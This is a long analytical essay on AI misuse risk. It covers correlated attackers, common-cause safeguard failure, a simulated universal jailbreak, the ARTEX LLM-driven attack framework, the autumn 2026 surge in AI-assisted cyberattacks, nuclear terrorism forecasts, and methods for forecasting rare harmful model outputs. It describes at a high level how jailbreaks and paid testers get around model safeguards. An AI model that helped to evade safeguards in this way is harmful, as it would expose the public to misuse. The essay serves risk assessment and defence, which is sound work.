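In the running example, attackers succeed once a year on average. If users are independent, the chance of ten or more successes in a year is about one in 9 million. Suppose instead that conditions favor every attacker in one year out of ten, with ten successes on average in such a year and none in the others. The average is still one a year, but the chance of ten or more successes in a given year is about 5%.

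| Successes in the year | Independent users | Favorable conditions one year in ten |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 63% | 10% |
| At least 2 | 26% | 10% |
| At least 3 | 8% | 10% |
| At least 5 | 0.4% | 9.7% |
| At least 10 | 0.00001% | 5.4% |
| At least 20 | one in 6 × 10^18 | 0.03% |

Independence gives the higher figure in the first two rows and the lower one from the third row on.

If successes average one a year, the chance of ten or more in a year can't exceed 10%, however they are linked. If years with ten or more successes came more often than one in ten, they alone would push the average above one. Assuming independence can therefore understate this chance by a factor of up to about 900,000, compared with at most 1.58 for the chance of at least one success.

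After the first success in a year, an average of 0.6 more follow if users are independent, compared with nine if successes come only in favorable years.

### When defenders run out of capacity

Suppose a country's emergency teams can contain five major attacks a year, and any further attack does its full damage. If users act independently and attacks average one a year, the teams run out of capacity in about one year in 1,700 and fail to contain about one attack in 1,450. If the attacks come only in years that favor attackers, with the same long-run average, the teams run out of capacity in about one year in 11 and fail to contain half of all attacks. They would need capacity for 19 attacks a year to run out as rarely as under independence.

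That capacity would be hard to justify in a budget, because nine years in ten would have no attacks. But a government that sized its teams by the average, or by a run of quiet years, would have too few people in the years with attacks.

Software defenders have the same problem over hours instead of years. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) advises organizations to automate the first steps of containment, such as isolating affected systems, because AI-driven attacks move faster than people can. ("Super Intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) Automatic containment can handle many attacks at once, which a small team can't. But Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that David Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects automated defenses to struggle to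 keep pace with attacks.

### Common-cause failure

Engineers who study nuclear reactors have long dealt with common-cause failures, in which one event defeats several safeguards at once. A reactor may have two pumps so that one can take over if the other fails. If each fails one time in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail one time in a million. But a flood, a design error or a bad maintenance procedure can disable both.

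The beta-factor model is the simplest way to include such events. It splits a component's failures into a share β (the Greek letter beta) that comes from a common cause and a remainder that is independent. As PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page from a software manual, explains, the model assumes that the common cause disables every component in the group. If Q is the chance that one component fails, the chance that all m components fail is approximately

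βQ + ((1 − β)Q)^m.

With Q at one in 1,000 and β at 10%, two pumps fail together about one time in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as under independence. Adding a third and a fourth pump barely helps, because the term βQ doesn't depend on the number of pumps.

Reactor analysts now mostly use more detailed models in which a shared cause can disable only some of the components. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 405 common-cause events at US nuclear plants from 1997 to 2020. Only 69 were complete failures, so the beta-factor model's all-or-nothing assumption is usually too pessimistic. In one data set for motor-driven pumps, about 1% of failure events disabled two pumps at once. Among failures with environmental causes, such as fire or extreme temperature, the share was about 3.5%.

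The number of events also fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about three a year in 2017–2020. Ma and colleagues warn that having fewer events makes the models' parameters harder to estimate.

#### One model, many users

All users of an AI system face the same model and the same filters, so one leaked way around them can work for everybody who wants to misuse the system. In this respect an AI model is more like software than like a set of pumps, which can wear out at different times even if they share a design. Copies of a program contain the same bugs, and Ma and colleagues treat redundant copies of software as a possible source of common-cause failure.

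The beta-factor model needs one change here, because a shared weakness won't make all 100 million users succeed when nearly all of them have no wish to do harm. Suppose instead that a serious shared weakness appears in one year out of 100 and adds ten successes on average in that year. The other successes are independent and average 0.9 a year. The total still averages one a year, and a tenth of it comes from the shared weakness, so β is 10%.

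The probability of at least one success is now 60%, compared with 63% under independence, so an analyst who looked only at that figure would hardly notice the change. But the chance of ten or more successes rises from one in 9 million to one in 150. Past experience would probably not reveal the problem either, because there is a 90% chance that the shared weakness would not appear in ten years.

Ignoring common causes of safeguard failure can also make the estimate of p too low. Suppose a harmful request must get past three safeguards, each of which misses one request in 100. Multiplying the miss rates gives a one-in-a-million chance of getting past all three. With β at 10%, the first term of the beta-factor formula gives one in 1,000. If an analyst had reached the running example's p by multiplying the three miss rates, the true p would be 1,000 times higher, and λ would be 1,000 successes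 a year instead of one. Assuming independence between safeguards, unlike assuming it between users, would then make the estimated chance of at least one success far too low. Safeguards that work in different ways should have a lower β, which is a reason to combine different kinds instead of stacking similar filters.

### When safeguards fail for everyone

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, simulated what might follow if every safeguard failed at once. In their simulation, beginners attempt to cause large-scale harm, with each attempt starting at a random time and taking at least two weeks. At a chosen moment, a universal jailbreak appears, which is an easy way to get the AI to answer any question as if it had no safeguards. People partway through an attempt then progress faster.

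Average risk rose quickly after the jailbreak and leveled off at a higher rate. It crossed the imagined developer's risk threshold three months after the safeguards failed. The developer needs one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access, so it would have time to act.

The three months are not a forecast. The parameters are illustrative, and the paper calls its underlying risk model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". Three of its choices matter here:

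- The delay exists because attempts take a long time. The paper leaves faster threats to future work. The AISI network test typically took GPT-6.2 Astra less than a day with its safeguards off, so a one-month response could come far too late for a cyberattack.
- The plotted risk is an average over many runs. Averages don't depend on links between users, so the curve can't show how often a single run would produce many successes close together.
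- The jailbreak doesn't change how many people try or when they start. If news of it attracted more people, the risk would cross the threshold sooner.

### Imitation

One successful attack can also prompt others, by giving people the idea or by proving that a method works. Amodei's footnote on fads in mass murder describes this kind of link between attacks.

Suppose each success prompts m further successes on average, whether it was itself a copy or not. One original success then leads to a total of

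1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m)

successes, as long as m is below 1. If m is one half, the total is two. If m is 0.9, it is ten. At 1 or above, the average grows without limit, until would-be attackers or targets run out or defenders close the opening.

Imitation doesn't change the chance of at least one success, because somebody has to go first. If the running example's p covers only people acting on their own, and each success prompts half a copy on average within the year, the at-least-one probability is still 63%. The expected count doubles to two, and the chance of ten or more successes rises to 2.8%. (This assumes that the number of copies each success prompts follows a Poisson distribution.)

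If the average of one success a year already includes the copies, there are only 0.5 original successes a year. The chance of at least one success in a year drops to 39%, but the chance of ten or more is still 1%, about 90,000 times what it would be if successes were independent. So it matters whether p was estimated from a period when people had a success to copy. For a harm that has never happened, there is no such period, so an estimate based on past behavior leaves out imitation.

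#### The spread of ARTEX

The recent spread of ARTEX, an attack tool, resembles imitation, although it involves attempts rather than successes. ARTEX is a framework that uses a language model to search a network for weaknesses. Its stated purpose is penetration testing, in which security staff attack their own organization's systems to find flaws. Its developer withdrew the code from public view on October 8, 2026, after security companies had linked the tool to real intrusions.

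The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that new installations visible on the internet rose from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after ARTEX was withdrawn. An English translation appeared the same day the original disappeared, and by late November people had copied its code to their own accounts more than 6,900 times.

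The withdrawal may not have caused the rise. Researchers found 8,427 installations between June and late November. Of these, 831 appeared before the withdrawal, far more than August's rate would produce, so growth had probably sped up already. The total also overstates the number of attackers, because it counts internet addresses. An installation that moves to a new address counts twice, and many installations belong to researchers and professional testers.

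People may have copied one another, or they may all have read the same news and found the same free tool. Either would produce a burst of installations. Preventing one successful attack also prevents its imitations if attackers copy successes, but it does nothing about the other attacks if a free tool is the cause. Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, counted 1,465 computers running exposed copies of the tool in early November and reports that researchers have linked it to several threat groups. That favors a shared cause, since the groups could have found the tool without knowing of one another.

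### When a new model changes p

A new AI model can raise p for everyone with access at once, as AISI's network test suggested. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* says such progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

Suppose an analyst measured p in the running example using last year's models. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that a new release raises everyone's p tenfold for the coming year, and an 80% chance that p stays the same.

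| Method | Expected successes | At least one | Ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old p, independent users | 1 | 63% | 0.00001% |
| Correct average p, independent users | 2.8 | 94% | 0.07% |
| Correct calculation | 2.8 | 71% | 11% |

Using the old per-user probability p makes every figure too low. Correcting the average fixes the expected number of successes, but it overstates the chance of at least one success and still understates the chance of ten or more by a factor of about 160. These remaining errors come from treating a release that affects everyone as if it affected each user independently.

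A developer can reduce the jump by releasing a model to a few vetted users first. This gives defenders time to find and fix weaknesses before most attackers have access, provided no comparable model is freely available.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

AI-assisted cyberattacks rose suddenly in autumn 2026. On September 22, Martin wrote that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* described "a marked rise" since September (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). In the United States, the FBI dates AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure to "at least October".

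Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, published monthly numbers of reports for 2026 in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (recent trends in leaks of personal data through unauthorized access).

| Period | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
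| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 |

*Double Trouble* (2026), a Nippon.com staff article, puts the total at 2,094, compared with 1,256 for the whole previous fiscal year.

The April, May and June figures vary about as much as independent reports at a steady rate would, although three months are too few to rule out links between reports. But at September's rate, 16 days in October would have produced about 162 reports, with a standard deviation of about 13. The actual figure is more than 50 standard deviations higher, which chance can't explain, so something must have changed that affected many reports at once.

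The count doesn't reveal what changed. Several explanations would produce the same jump:

- Cheaper and better tools raised the chance of success for many attackers.
- A few attackers became far more active. The hacker who broke into more than 100 companies' sites began on September 25.
- Attackers copied one another.
- Single break-ins at shared suppliers led to many reports.
- Companies became more likely to notice break-ins or report them.

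The supplier explanation could matter a great deal. The Personal Information Protection Commission notes that a company and its contractor may both report the same event. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reports that a single attack on November 13 on KARTE, a Japanese information service, caused data breaches affecting about 2,200 companies. If each company had filed a report, that attack alone would have produced more reports than were filed from April to mid-October. The article also cites a private survey that found 237 breach cases in November, 52 of them at cloud service providers. That survey evidently didn't count each affected company separately, so its totals aren't comparable with the regulator's.

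AI's role in the breaches is also uncertain. *Double Trouble* describes many of them only as "thought to be" AI-assisted, and the regulator's table doesn't record which tools attackers used. The table also leaves out finance and telecommunications companies, which report elsewhere, and its figures are preliminary.

The British and American warnings are better evidence of a shared cause because they name tools. The NCSC identified ARTEX as the main framework drawing attention, and Martin reports an FBI warning that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. Attackers ran such frameworks on cheap open models or on illegally resold access. The NCSC found no new kinds of weakness in these attacks and thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This is consistent with a shared tool making familiar attacks faster and cheaper for many separate groups.

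But neither agency's warning includes a count of attacks or attackers. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that the FBI didn't identify those responsible, and that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Those attacks could have come from many groups or a few busy ones. The similar timing in three countries points to something international, but one attacker can work in all three at once, and publicity about ARTEX may have led investigators everywhere to look for it.

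To measure how strongly attackers are linked, agencies would need to publish the number of separate break-ins, with the date of each and the tool and actor behind it where known. They could then check whether attacks by different groups still cluster when each supplier break-in is counted only once. These data would cover ordinary data theft, where attacks are common enough to count. They would provide little evidence of how strongly attackers are linked in a mass-casualty attack, which depends on different skills and motives.

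## Does the record show that compounding overstates real harm?

Most internet users get through a year without serious harm, even though many reuse passwords and ignore security warnings. Florêncio and Herley (2011) tried to explain why in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*. Security experts often compare a system to a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. If that comparison were enough to predict harm, anyone with a serious weakness should expect to become a victim, and harm would be widespread because so many users have such weaknesses.

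The argument about AI misuse has the same structure as the one about internet crime. If the reasoning failed badly for internet crime, we have a reason to distrust it for AI.

Florêncio and Herley argue that someone who attacks people in bulk has to make money on average. Some people use their dog's name as a bank password, so knowing the name may occasionally open an account. But finding the dogs' names for a million users costs far more than the information is worth. As an invented example, suppose each name costs $1 to find, one name in 10,000 opens an account, and an account yields $500. A million names then cost $1 million and bring in $50,000. A hundred of those million users have a real weakness, but an attacker would lose money by finding and exploiting it.

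### Profit and attention

Herley argues in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* that the roughly two billion people then online couldn't each face a determined attacker who keeps trying until something works, because there weren't two billion attackers. Even two million attackers, about a third of the number of software developers in the world, would mean only one for every 1,000 users.

Spam costs almost nothing per extra victim, so attackers send it to everyone. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) points out that attacks requiring effort for each victim reach only a tiny fraction of users. These attacks are profitable only if the attacker can tell which users are worth the effort.

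Profitable targets are hard to identify when they are rare. Suppose one user in 10,000 is profitable to attack, and the attacker needs one success in 20 tries to break even. The attacker then needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else. For comparison, Herley cites figures showing that a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it.

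A sign that a user is a profitable target becomes less reliable as such targets become rarer. If a sign gives a 90% chance that a user is profitable when one user in 100 is, the same sign gives only about a 0.9% chance when one user in 100,000 is. Herley calculates 0.09% for the second case because he uses an approximation that works only for small probabilities.

All of this applies to attackers who want money, as Herley says repeatedly. Someone who wants to kill a large number of people doesn't need attacks to pay for themselves. A terrorist group has a limited budget, so costs still matter to it, but it can spend everything on one attempt and consider a single success worth the money. The internet's record is therefore weak evidence about the attackers in Amodei's argument.

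It may also be a poor guide to future theft, because AI reduces the cost per victim. If software can find each dog's name for one cent, finding a million names costs $10,000 and still brings in $50,000. The number of people involved also matters less, because one person's AI agents can give many targets individual attention, as the e-commerce hacker's did.

net.wars' *The Sutton effect* describes an early study in which Ben Collier, Jack Hughes and Daniel Thomas found that vibe coding, or having AI write software from plain-language requests, had not yet changed the cybercrime business much. But writing programs with AI is different from letting agents carry out attacks, which many attackers did in autumn 2026.

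### Small errors in a very small probability

The arithmetic that works against attackers also makes it hard to count dangerous users. Suppose one user in a million is dangerous and a detector wrongly flags one harmless user in 10,000. Among 100 million users, it would flag about 10,000 harmless ones. Even if it also caught all 100 dangerous users, about 99% of its flags would be false.

An analyst who treated every flag as a true case would estimate 10,100 cases instead of 100. If there were only one true case among the 100 million, as in the running example, the estimate would be about 10,000 times too high. Missed cases usually distort the estimate less. A detector that misses nine out of ten cases makes the estimate only ten times too low, though one that catches nobody can make a real danger look like zero.

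Surveys have a similar problem. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), Florêncio and Herley examined how researchers estimate national losses from cybercrime. If a survey asks 1,000 people what they lost and scales the answers up to a population of 200 million, each dollar claimed adds $200,000 to the total, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion.

In a 2006 survey of identity theft, the US Federal Trade Commission reached nearly 5,000 people and discarded two answers as implausible. Including those two would have added $37.3 billion to its estimate of losses, roughly tripling it.

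Errors in reported losses don't cancel out, because people can't report a loss below zero but can exaggerate one without limit. False reports distort the results more when real cases are rare. If 1% of people are victims and another 1% are habitual liars, up to half of the reported cases could be made up. When victims are rarer than liars, a bigger survey doesn't help, because it includes more of both.

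No survey could measure the p in the running example. A survey of a million users would include, on average, 0.01 people who had caused the harm that year. If one respondent in 10,000 lied or misread the question, the survey would record 100 false cases.

None of this proves that the true losses are small. Florêncio and Herley also show that a survey can miss much of the total even when respondents answer honestly. In their model of US wealth, the richest 0.01% of households own about 11% of the wealth, but only about one in ten surveys of 1,000 households would include any of them. The other nine would tend to underestimate total wealth. The harm from AI misuse may be just as concentrated, with most of it coming from a few disasters. A short record with no disasters would then make the average harm look too low.

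### Adding over people and multiplying over steps

Intuition about very small probabilities also causes errors. Someone who calls an event "one in a million" usually means that it will practically never happen. But if each of 100 million users has a one-in-a-million chance of success each year, the expected number of successes is 100 a year. If the true chance were one in ten billion, the expected number would be 0.01, and few people could tell by intuition which probability was closer.

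Some writers call this the reverse multiple-stage fallacy. An analyst lists many ways for something to happen, overestimates the chance of each by a little, and adds them up until the total looks large. Here each of the 100 million users is one of the "ways", so a tiny overestimate per user is added 100 million times.

The name comes from the multiple-stage fallacy, a mistake in the other direction that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, described during the 2016 US presidential primaries. The year before, the forecaster Nate Silver had listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave each stage a 50% chance and multiplied them to get about 2%. When Trump had passed four stages, the same calculation put his chance at 25%, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

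Yudkowsky blames three habits for such low answers:

- People multiply each stage's chance as it looks from the start. They should ask how likely it is given that every earlier stage has gone well. A candidate who has already won four surprising victories is probably stronger than anyone thought.
- They forget that there may be another route to the same result.
- They avoid giving chances close to 100%, so adding more stages can make anything look unlikely.

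People disagree about whether multiplying the probabilities of successive stages is a fallacy. Yudkowsky gave Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) as an especially bad example. Kaufman replied that his figures already took the earlier stages into account, and that he wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy. In the later discussion, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters multiplied stages all the time. One surprising election result doesn't show that those forecasters were wrong to use the method.

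A misuse estimate can contain both errors. The analyst may multiply the probabilities of several steps to get p, which tends to make p too low, and then multiply p by the number of users, so any error in p throws the total off by the same factor. There is no reason to expect the errors to cancel.

### Two decades of nuclear terrorism forecasts

Nuclear terrorism is a useful test because forecasters have used both methods on it and enough time has passed to check some of their forecasts.

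Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, used the one-minus-product calculation with attempts in place of users. In his example, two terrorist groups want a nuclear bomb and have some chance of getting one. Each has a 30% chance per year of making a serious attempt, so there are 0.6 attempts a year on average. An attempt has a 20% chance of obtaining a weapon or the material for one, whether through theft, the black market or a friendly state. The group then has a 40% chance of producing a working bomb and a 70% chance of delivering it. Multiplying the three gives 5.6% per attempt, and the yearly chance of an attack is

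1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6 ≈ 3.4%.

Over ten years, that comes to 29%.

Some models before Bunn's gave every site with bomb material a fixed chance of theft, so doubling the number of sites doubled the risk. Bunn objected that there are only a few groups, making a few attempts, and that adding sites doesn't add thieves. The distinction between sites and thieves is the same as the one between accounts and actors.

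Bunn's formula treats attempts and years as independent and keeps the probabilities constant throughout the decade. He knew that the factors influence one another, since a group that expects to fail is less likely to try, and he adjusted the inputs by hand to account for this. In one scenario, he assumes that better security makes thefts and black-market purchases less likely to succeed and also discourages a fifth of all attempts, which lowers the ten-year risk to 14%.

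In another scenario, Bunn considers a policy that eliminates 20% of the groups and makes the rest 40% less likely to succeed. He concludes that the ten-year risk would fall from 29% to 9.4%, but he uses the yearly probability, 3.4%, where he should use the chance per attempt, 5.6%. The correct result is about 15%, roughly half the original risk.

Bunn's inputs affect the result more than this slip does. He knew of three to six attempts in the previous 15 years, which suggests a yearly chance of 10% to 20% for each of two groups. He used 30% to allow for undetected attempts. With only the known attempts, the ten-year risk would be between 11% and 21%.

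Experts who didn't use the model gave similar answers. The Acronym Institute's *29% probability of nuclear attack in the next ten years* (2005) summarizes a survey by US Senator Richard Lugar whose average estimate was also 29%. Bunn says the match is a coincidence.

Other forecasts were higher. In December 2008, a commission created by the US Congress judged in its report *World at Risk* that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, unless governments acted urgently. It thought biological weapons were more likely to be used than other kinds. The commission gave no formula, so there are no independence assumptions to examine. But a chance above 50% over five years implies at least 13% a year if the rate is constant. No such attack took place, unless you count the ricin letters that Americans sent to officials in 2013,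 which killed nobody.

Allison (2018) recalls in *Nuclear Terrorism* that in 2004 he judged a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years more likely than not, and that he bet colleagues $51 against $49 that one would happen by the end of 2014. He lost the bet and said he was happy to have lost. He then put the chance of an attack by the end of 2024 at 51% or higher, and again no attack happened.

#### Twenty barriers

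The political scientist John Mueller used the opposite method. In *The Atomic Terrorist*, a 2008 paper, he listed about 20 barriers that a group would have to overcome to build and use a nuclear bomb. A group with an even chance at each barrier would overcome all 20 about one time in a million, and a group with a one-in-three chance at each would do so about one time in 3.5 billion. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly advised policymakers in 2022 that the likelihood of terrorists acquiring a nuclear weapon was "vanishingly low".

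Mueller's result depends strongly on whether the barriers are linked. Suppose one group in 100 is very competent and overcomes each of the 20 barriers 90% of the time, while the rest do so a third of the time. The average pass rate at each barrier is 34%, which multiplied across all 20 gives about one in 2.5 billion. But the competent group gets through all 20 barriers 12% of the time, so the true average over all groups is about one in 800. Treating the barriers as independent makes the estimate about three million times too low.

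Multiplying is still correct if each figure is a group's chance of passing a barrier given that it has passed all the earlier ones. The later figures should then rise, because only capable groups get that far. Using one chance in three for every barrier leaves out this rise.

Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, report that estimates of the yearly chance of an attack range from one in three billion (Mueller) to more than one in two (Allison), a difference of nine orders of magnitude. But Mueller's figure is per attempt, and Allison's is per decade, equivalent to about 7% a year. With the units corrected, the gap is still more than eight orders of magnitude.

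Downes and Hobbs conclude that nuclear terrorism is a "virtual risk", meaning one with so little data that any number is speculation. One of their examples is Bunn's estimate that an attempt to buy nuclear material on the black market has a 20% chance of success. The record behind that estimate covers only two groups, al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, and neither obtained any material. Downes and Hobbs would use models like Bunn's only to find out where experts disagree and what to study next.

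#### Checking the forecasts

No nuclear terrorist attack has occurred in the roughly 20 years since these forecasts. The table gives the chance of 20 years without an attack, assuming that each yearly rate was correct and constant and that the years were independent.

| Yearly chance of an attack | Where it comes from | Chance of no attack in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | A claim that Arms Control Wonk (2007) disputed | 1% |
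| 10% | An illustration in Allison | 12% |
| 7% | Allison's 51% per decade | 24% |
| 3.4% | Bunn | 50% |
| 2% | Arms Control Wonk's own view | 67% |
| One in 6 billion | Mueller's lower odds, with Bunn's 0.6 attempts a year | nearly 100% |

The record is strong evidence against a risk of 20% a year. The blog Arms Control Wonk pointed out at the time that this rate would compound to nearly 90% in ten years, and said it was ten times too high. There is little in the record against Bunn's estimate, since his numbers give an even chance of what happened.

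Allison compares his failed forecast to a slightly weighted coin that lands tails, a result that is almost no evidence about the coin. He argues that only a lifetime of decades without an attack would prove him wrong. At his rate, the chance of no attack would fall below 5% only after about 42 years, so his argument has some merit by that standard. But the record favors a rate near zero over his. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely in 2004 should have given Allison's a probability of only about 19% by 2024.

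For Bunn's rate, the same calculation lowers the probability that the rate is right from 50% to 33% after 20 years without an attack. The chance of an attack in the following decade is then about 10%, because there is a one-in-three chance that the risk is 29% and otherwise it is close to zero. Compounding Bunn's rate as if it were certain would give 29% for that decade, regardless of how many years had passed without an attack.

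Allison also asks whether the world was lucky or lowered the risk. He lists more than 50 civilian reactors that had closed or stopped using highly enriched uranium, and over a dozen countries that had given up all their weapons-usable material. The 2004 forecast and the commission's were both warnings about what would happen without further action. If the action worked, the forecasts could have been right about the danger, and the absence of attacks doesn't show whether they were.

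Allison admits that analysts misjudged terrorism more generally. He thinks someone who bet just after September 11, 2001 that no terrorist attack would kill more than 100 people in the United States over the next 16 years could have got odds of 1,000 to 1, and would have won. He thinks terrorists had plenty of motive, means and opportunity but lacked organization and technical skill. He adds that if they gained these, the picture could change "dramatically overnight".

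### What can a record of zero attacks rule out?

If attacks are independent and happen at an average rate of r a year, the chance of none in T years is e^(−rT). This falls to 5% when rT is about 3, the natural logarithm of 20. So a record of zero attacks in T years rules out rates above about 3/T a year with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

Twenty years without a nuclear terrorist attack rule out only rates above 0.15 a year. Counting from 1945 lowers the limit to 0.037, which is close to Bunn's estimate. But Bunn argues that there may have been no group with both the ambition and any chance of success until the late 1980s. Years with no possible attacker are no evidence of how likely an attacker is to succeed. Counting from 1988 gives a limit of about 0.08 a year.

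Correlation between attacks weakens the rule further. If successes come in batches of 20 from the same actor, T years without a success are consistent with up to 3/T batches a year, and so up to 60/T successes a year. A danger that arises only when conditions favor every attacker at once can also go unseen for decades.

The record for AI is much shorter. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and nobody has publicly documented a mass-casualty biological attack that depended on AI. Four years without one are still consistent with a rate of up to 0.75 attacks a year, which would mean a 53% chance of at least one in the next year. The true rate is probably far lower, but we infer that from what we know about attackers and laboratories rather than from the four-year record.

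Growth in users makes the record even weaker evidence. Suppose the number of users doubled every year, from 100 million in the first year to 800 million in the fourth, and none of them succeeded. That adds up to 1.5 billion user-years, more than half of them from the fourth year, and the rule of three puts the upper limit on p at two in a billion. At that limit, 1.6 billion users in the fifth year would mean an expected 3.2 successes and a 96% chance of at least one.

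These limits also assume that p hasn't changed. As AISI's network test suggested, a record built up with one generation of models may be a poor guide to the next. If only the last six months are relevant, a record of zero attacks is consistent with a rate of up to six a year.

### Is AI a normal technology?

How far the old record applies to AI depends partly on how quickly AI changes the world outside the computer. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's effects will take decades to spread, as electricity's did, because people and organizations are slow to change how they work. They also think that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe have no sound basis.

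Their view of misuse is close to Herley's. They see an AI model's abilities as only one part of an attack and would put the main defenses elsewhere. A model that helps write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from fraud, but an email filter can stop the fraud whoever wrote it. If ordinary defenses like this keep working, multiplying a model's abilities by its number of users will continue to overstate the harm.

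In its reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the forecasting group AI Futures Project argues that people are already adopting AI much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Authors from both sides later agreed in a joint essay that AI is a normal technology for now, but that a system able to do nearly everything people can do would not be one. On that view, the record of earlier technologies is a guide only until AI reaches some level of ability, and the two sides disagree about how soon that will happen.

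For cyberattacks, the jump in autumn 2026 suggests that attackers can adopt new tools within weeks, even if large organizations take years. But the NCSC thinks good security practice would have stopped nearly all of the attacks it saw, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of where to put the defenses. There is much less evidence on biological attacks, since the only large laboratory trial used models from mid-2025.

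## How do current AI risk models handle dependence, and how could the calculation be done better?

Most current models of AI misuse calculate expected harm, which doesn't depend on whether attackers are linked, so they avoid the main weakness of the one-minus-product calculation. But an expected total can't distinguish steady small losses from a small chance of catastrophe. Of four models from 2025 and 2026, one forecasts how often a language model will give harmful answers, and the other three multiply the number of attacks by their chance of success and the damage each one does.

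### Forecasting rare answers from small tests

Jones and colleagues use the one-minus-product calculation directly, with queries in place of users. A developer may test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to people who send billions a day, so a harmful answer that never appears in testing can still appear in use.

One method starts from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one randomly sampled answer to it is harmful. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer. The answers are independent of one another, as in the tests by Angell and colleagues.

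Much of the risk comes from a few unusually dangerous queries, and a small test probably contains none of the worst ones. Jones and colleagues estimate their elicitation probabilities by extrapolation:

1. Take the ten test queries with the highest elicitation probabilities.
2. Convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of how rare such a query is.
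4. Extend the line to queries too rare to appear in the test.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. It means each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of the highest probability by the same proportion. If the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−8 and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10^−6, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. Two more steps take it to 4.5 and then to about 3.4, so the worst query in 100,000 would produce a harmful answer about one time in 2,400. From 1,000 to 100,000 queries, the worst query's probability grows about 400-fold while the number of queries grows only 100-fold, so scaling up the average from the small test would underestimate the risk.

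Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average. If a forecast of 3% were off by that much, the true risk would be about 60% or 0.15%.

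The forecasts cover what text the model produces, not whether that text causes harm, and most of the misuse tests measured the chance of one particular sentence. The simulated attackers drew their queries from a fixed set of instructions, whereas a real attacker can learn from a refusal and adapt. The method also assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, so it can't account for a leaked jailbreak that changes what many people ask at once.

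The number of queries also differs from the number of people who get useful answers. Someone who asks 10,000 times may need only one useful answer, and can pass it on to others who never asked.

### What an expected total still assumes

In their safety case for misuse safeguards, Clymer and colleagues calculate the yearly risk as

expected attempts × average chance of success × expected damage per success.

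An attacker's chance of success depends on how long they keep trying, so the risk model averages that chance over how long different people are willing to try. It does this with and without the AI assistant, and the difference is the risk the assistant adds.

The model represents safeguards as a delay. Suppose a beginner using an assistant without safeguards would reach a 1% chance of success after 100 days, and getting the same help despite safeguards takes another 50 days. The beginner would then need 150 days to reach 1%, so anyone who gives up after 120 days would never reach it. To measure the delay, the developer pays testers to get around the safeguards and records how long they take.

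Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions, "some of which are false", including that attempts are independent. The expected total can be calculated without assuming independence, but only if the damage per success stays the same as successes become more common.

In the earlier example, the first success in a year causes 100 units of harm and each further one causes 20. If successes average 0.1 a year without AI, expected harm is 9.6 units a year, or 96 per success. If AI raises the average to one a year and users are independent, expected harm rises by 61 units to 71. An analyst who assumed that harm stayed at 96 per success would overestimate the increase at about 87. The same shortcut underestimates the increase when each further success adds more harm than the last. In the hospital example, where harm is 100 times the square of the number of successes, the shortcut gives an increase of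 99 units, while the true increase is 189.

Multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate also assumes that the two are unrelated. Suppose that in nine years out of ten there are 100 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success. In the tenth year a new tool appears, and there are 1,000 attempts, each with a 5% chance. Successes average 5.9 a year. Multiplying the average number of attempts, 190, by the average of the yearly success rates, 1.4%, gives only 2.7. The correct rate is the average over all attempts, 3.1%, which gives more weight to the year with the most attempts.

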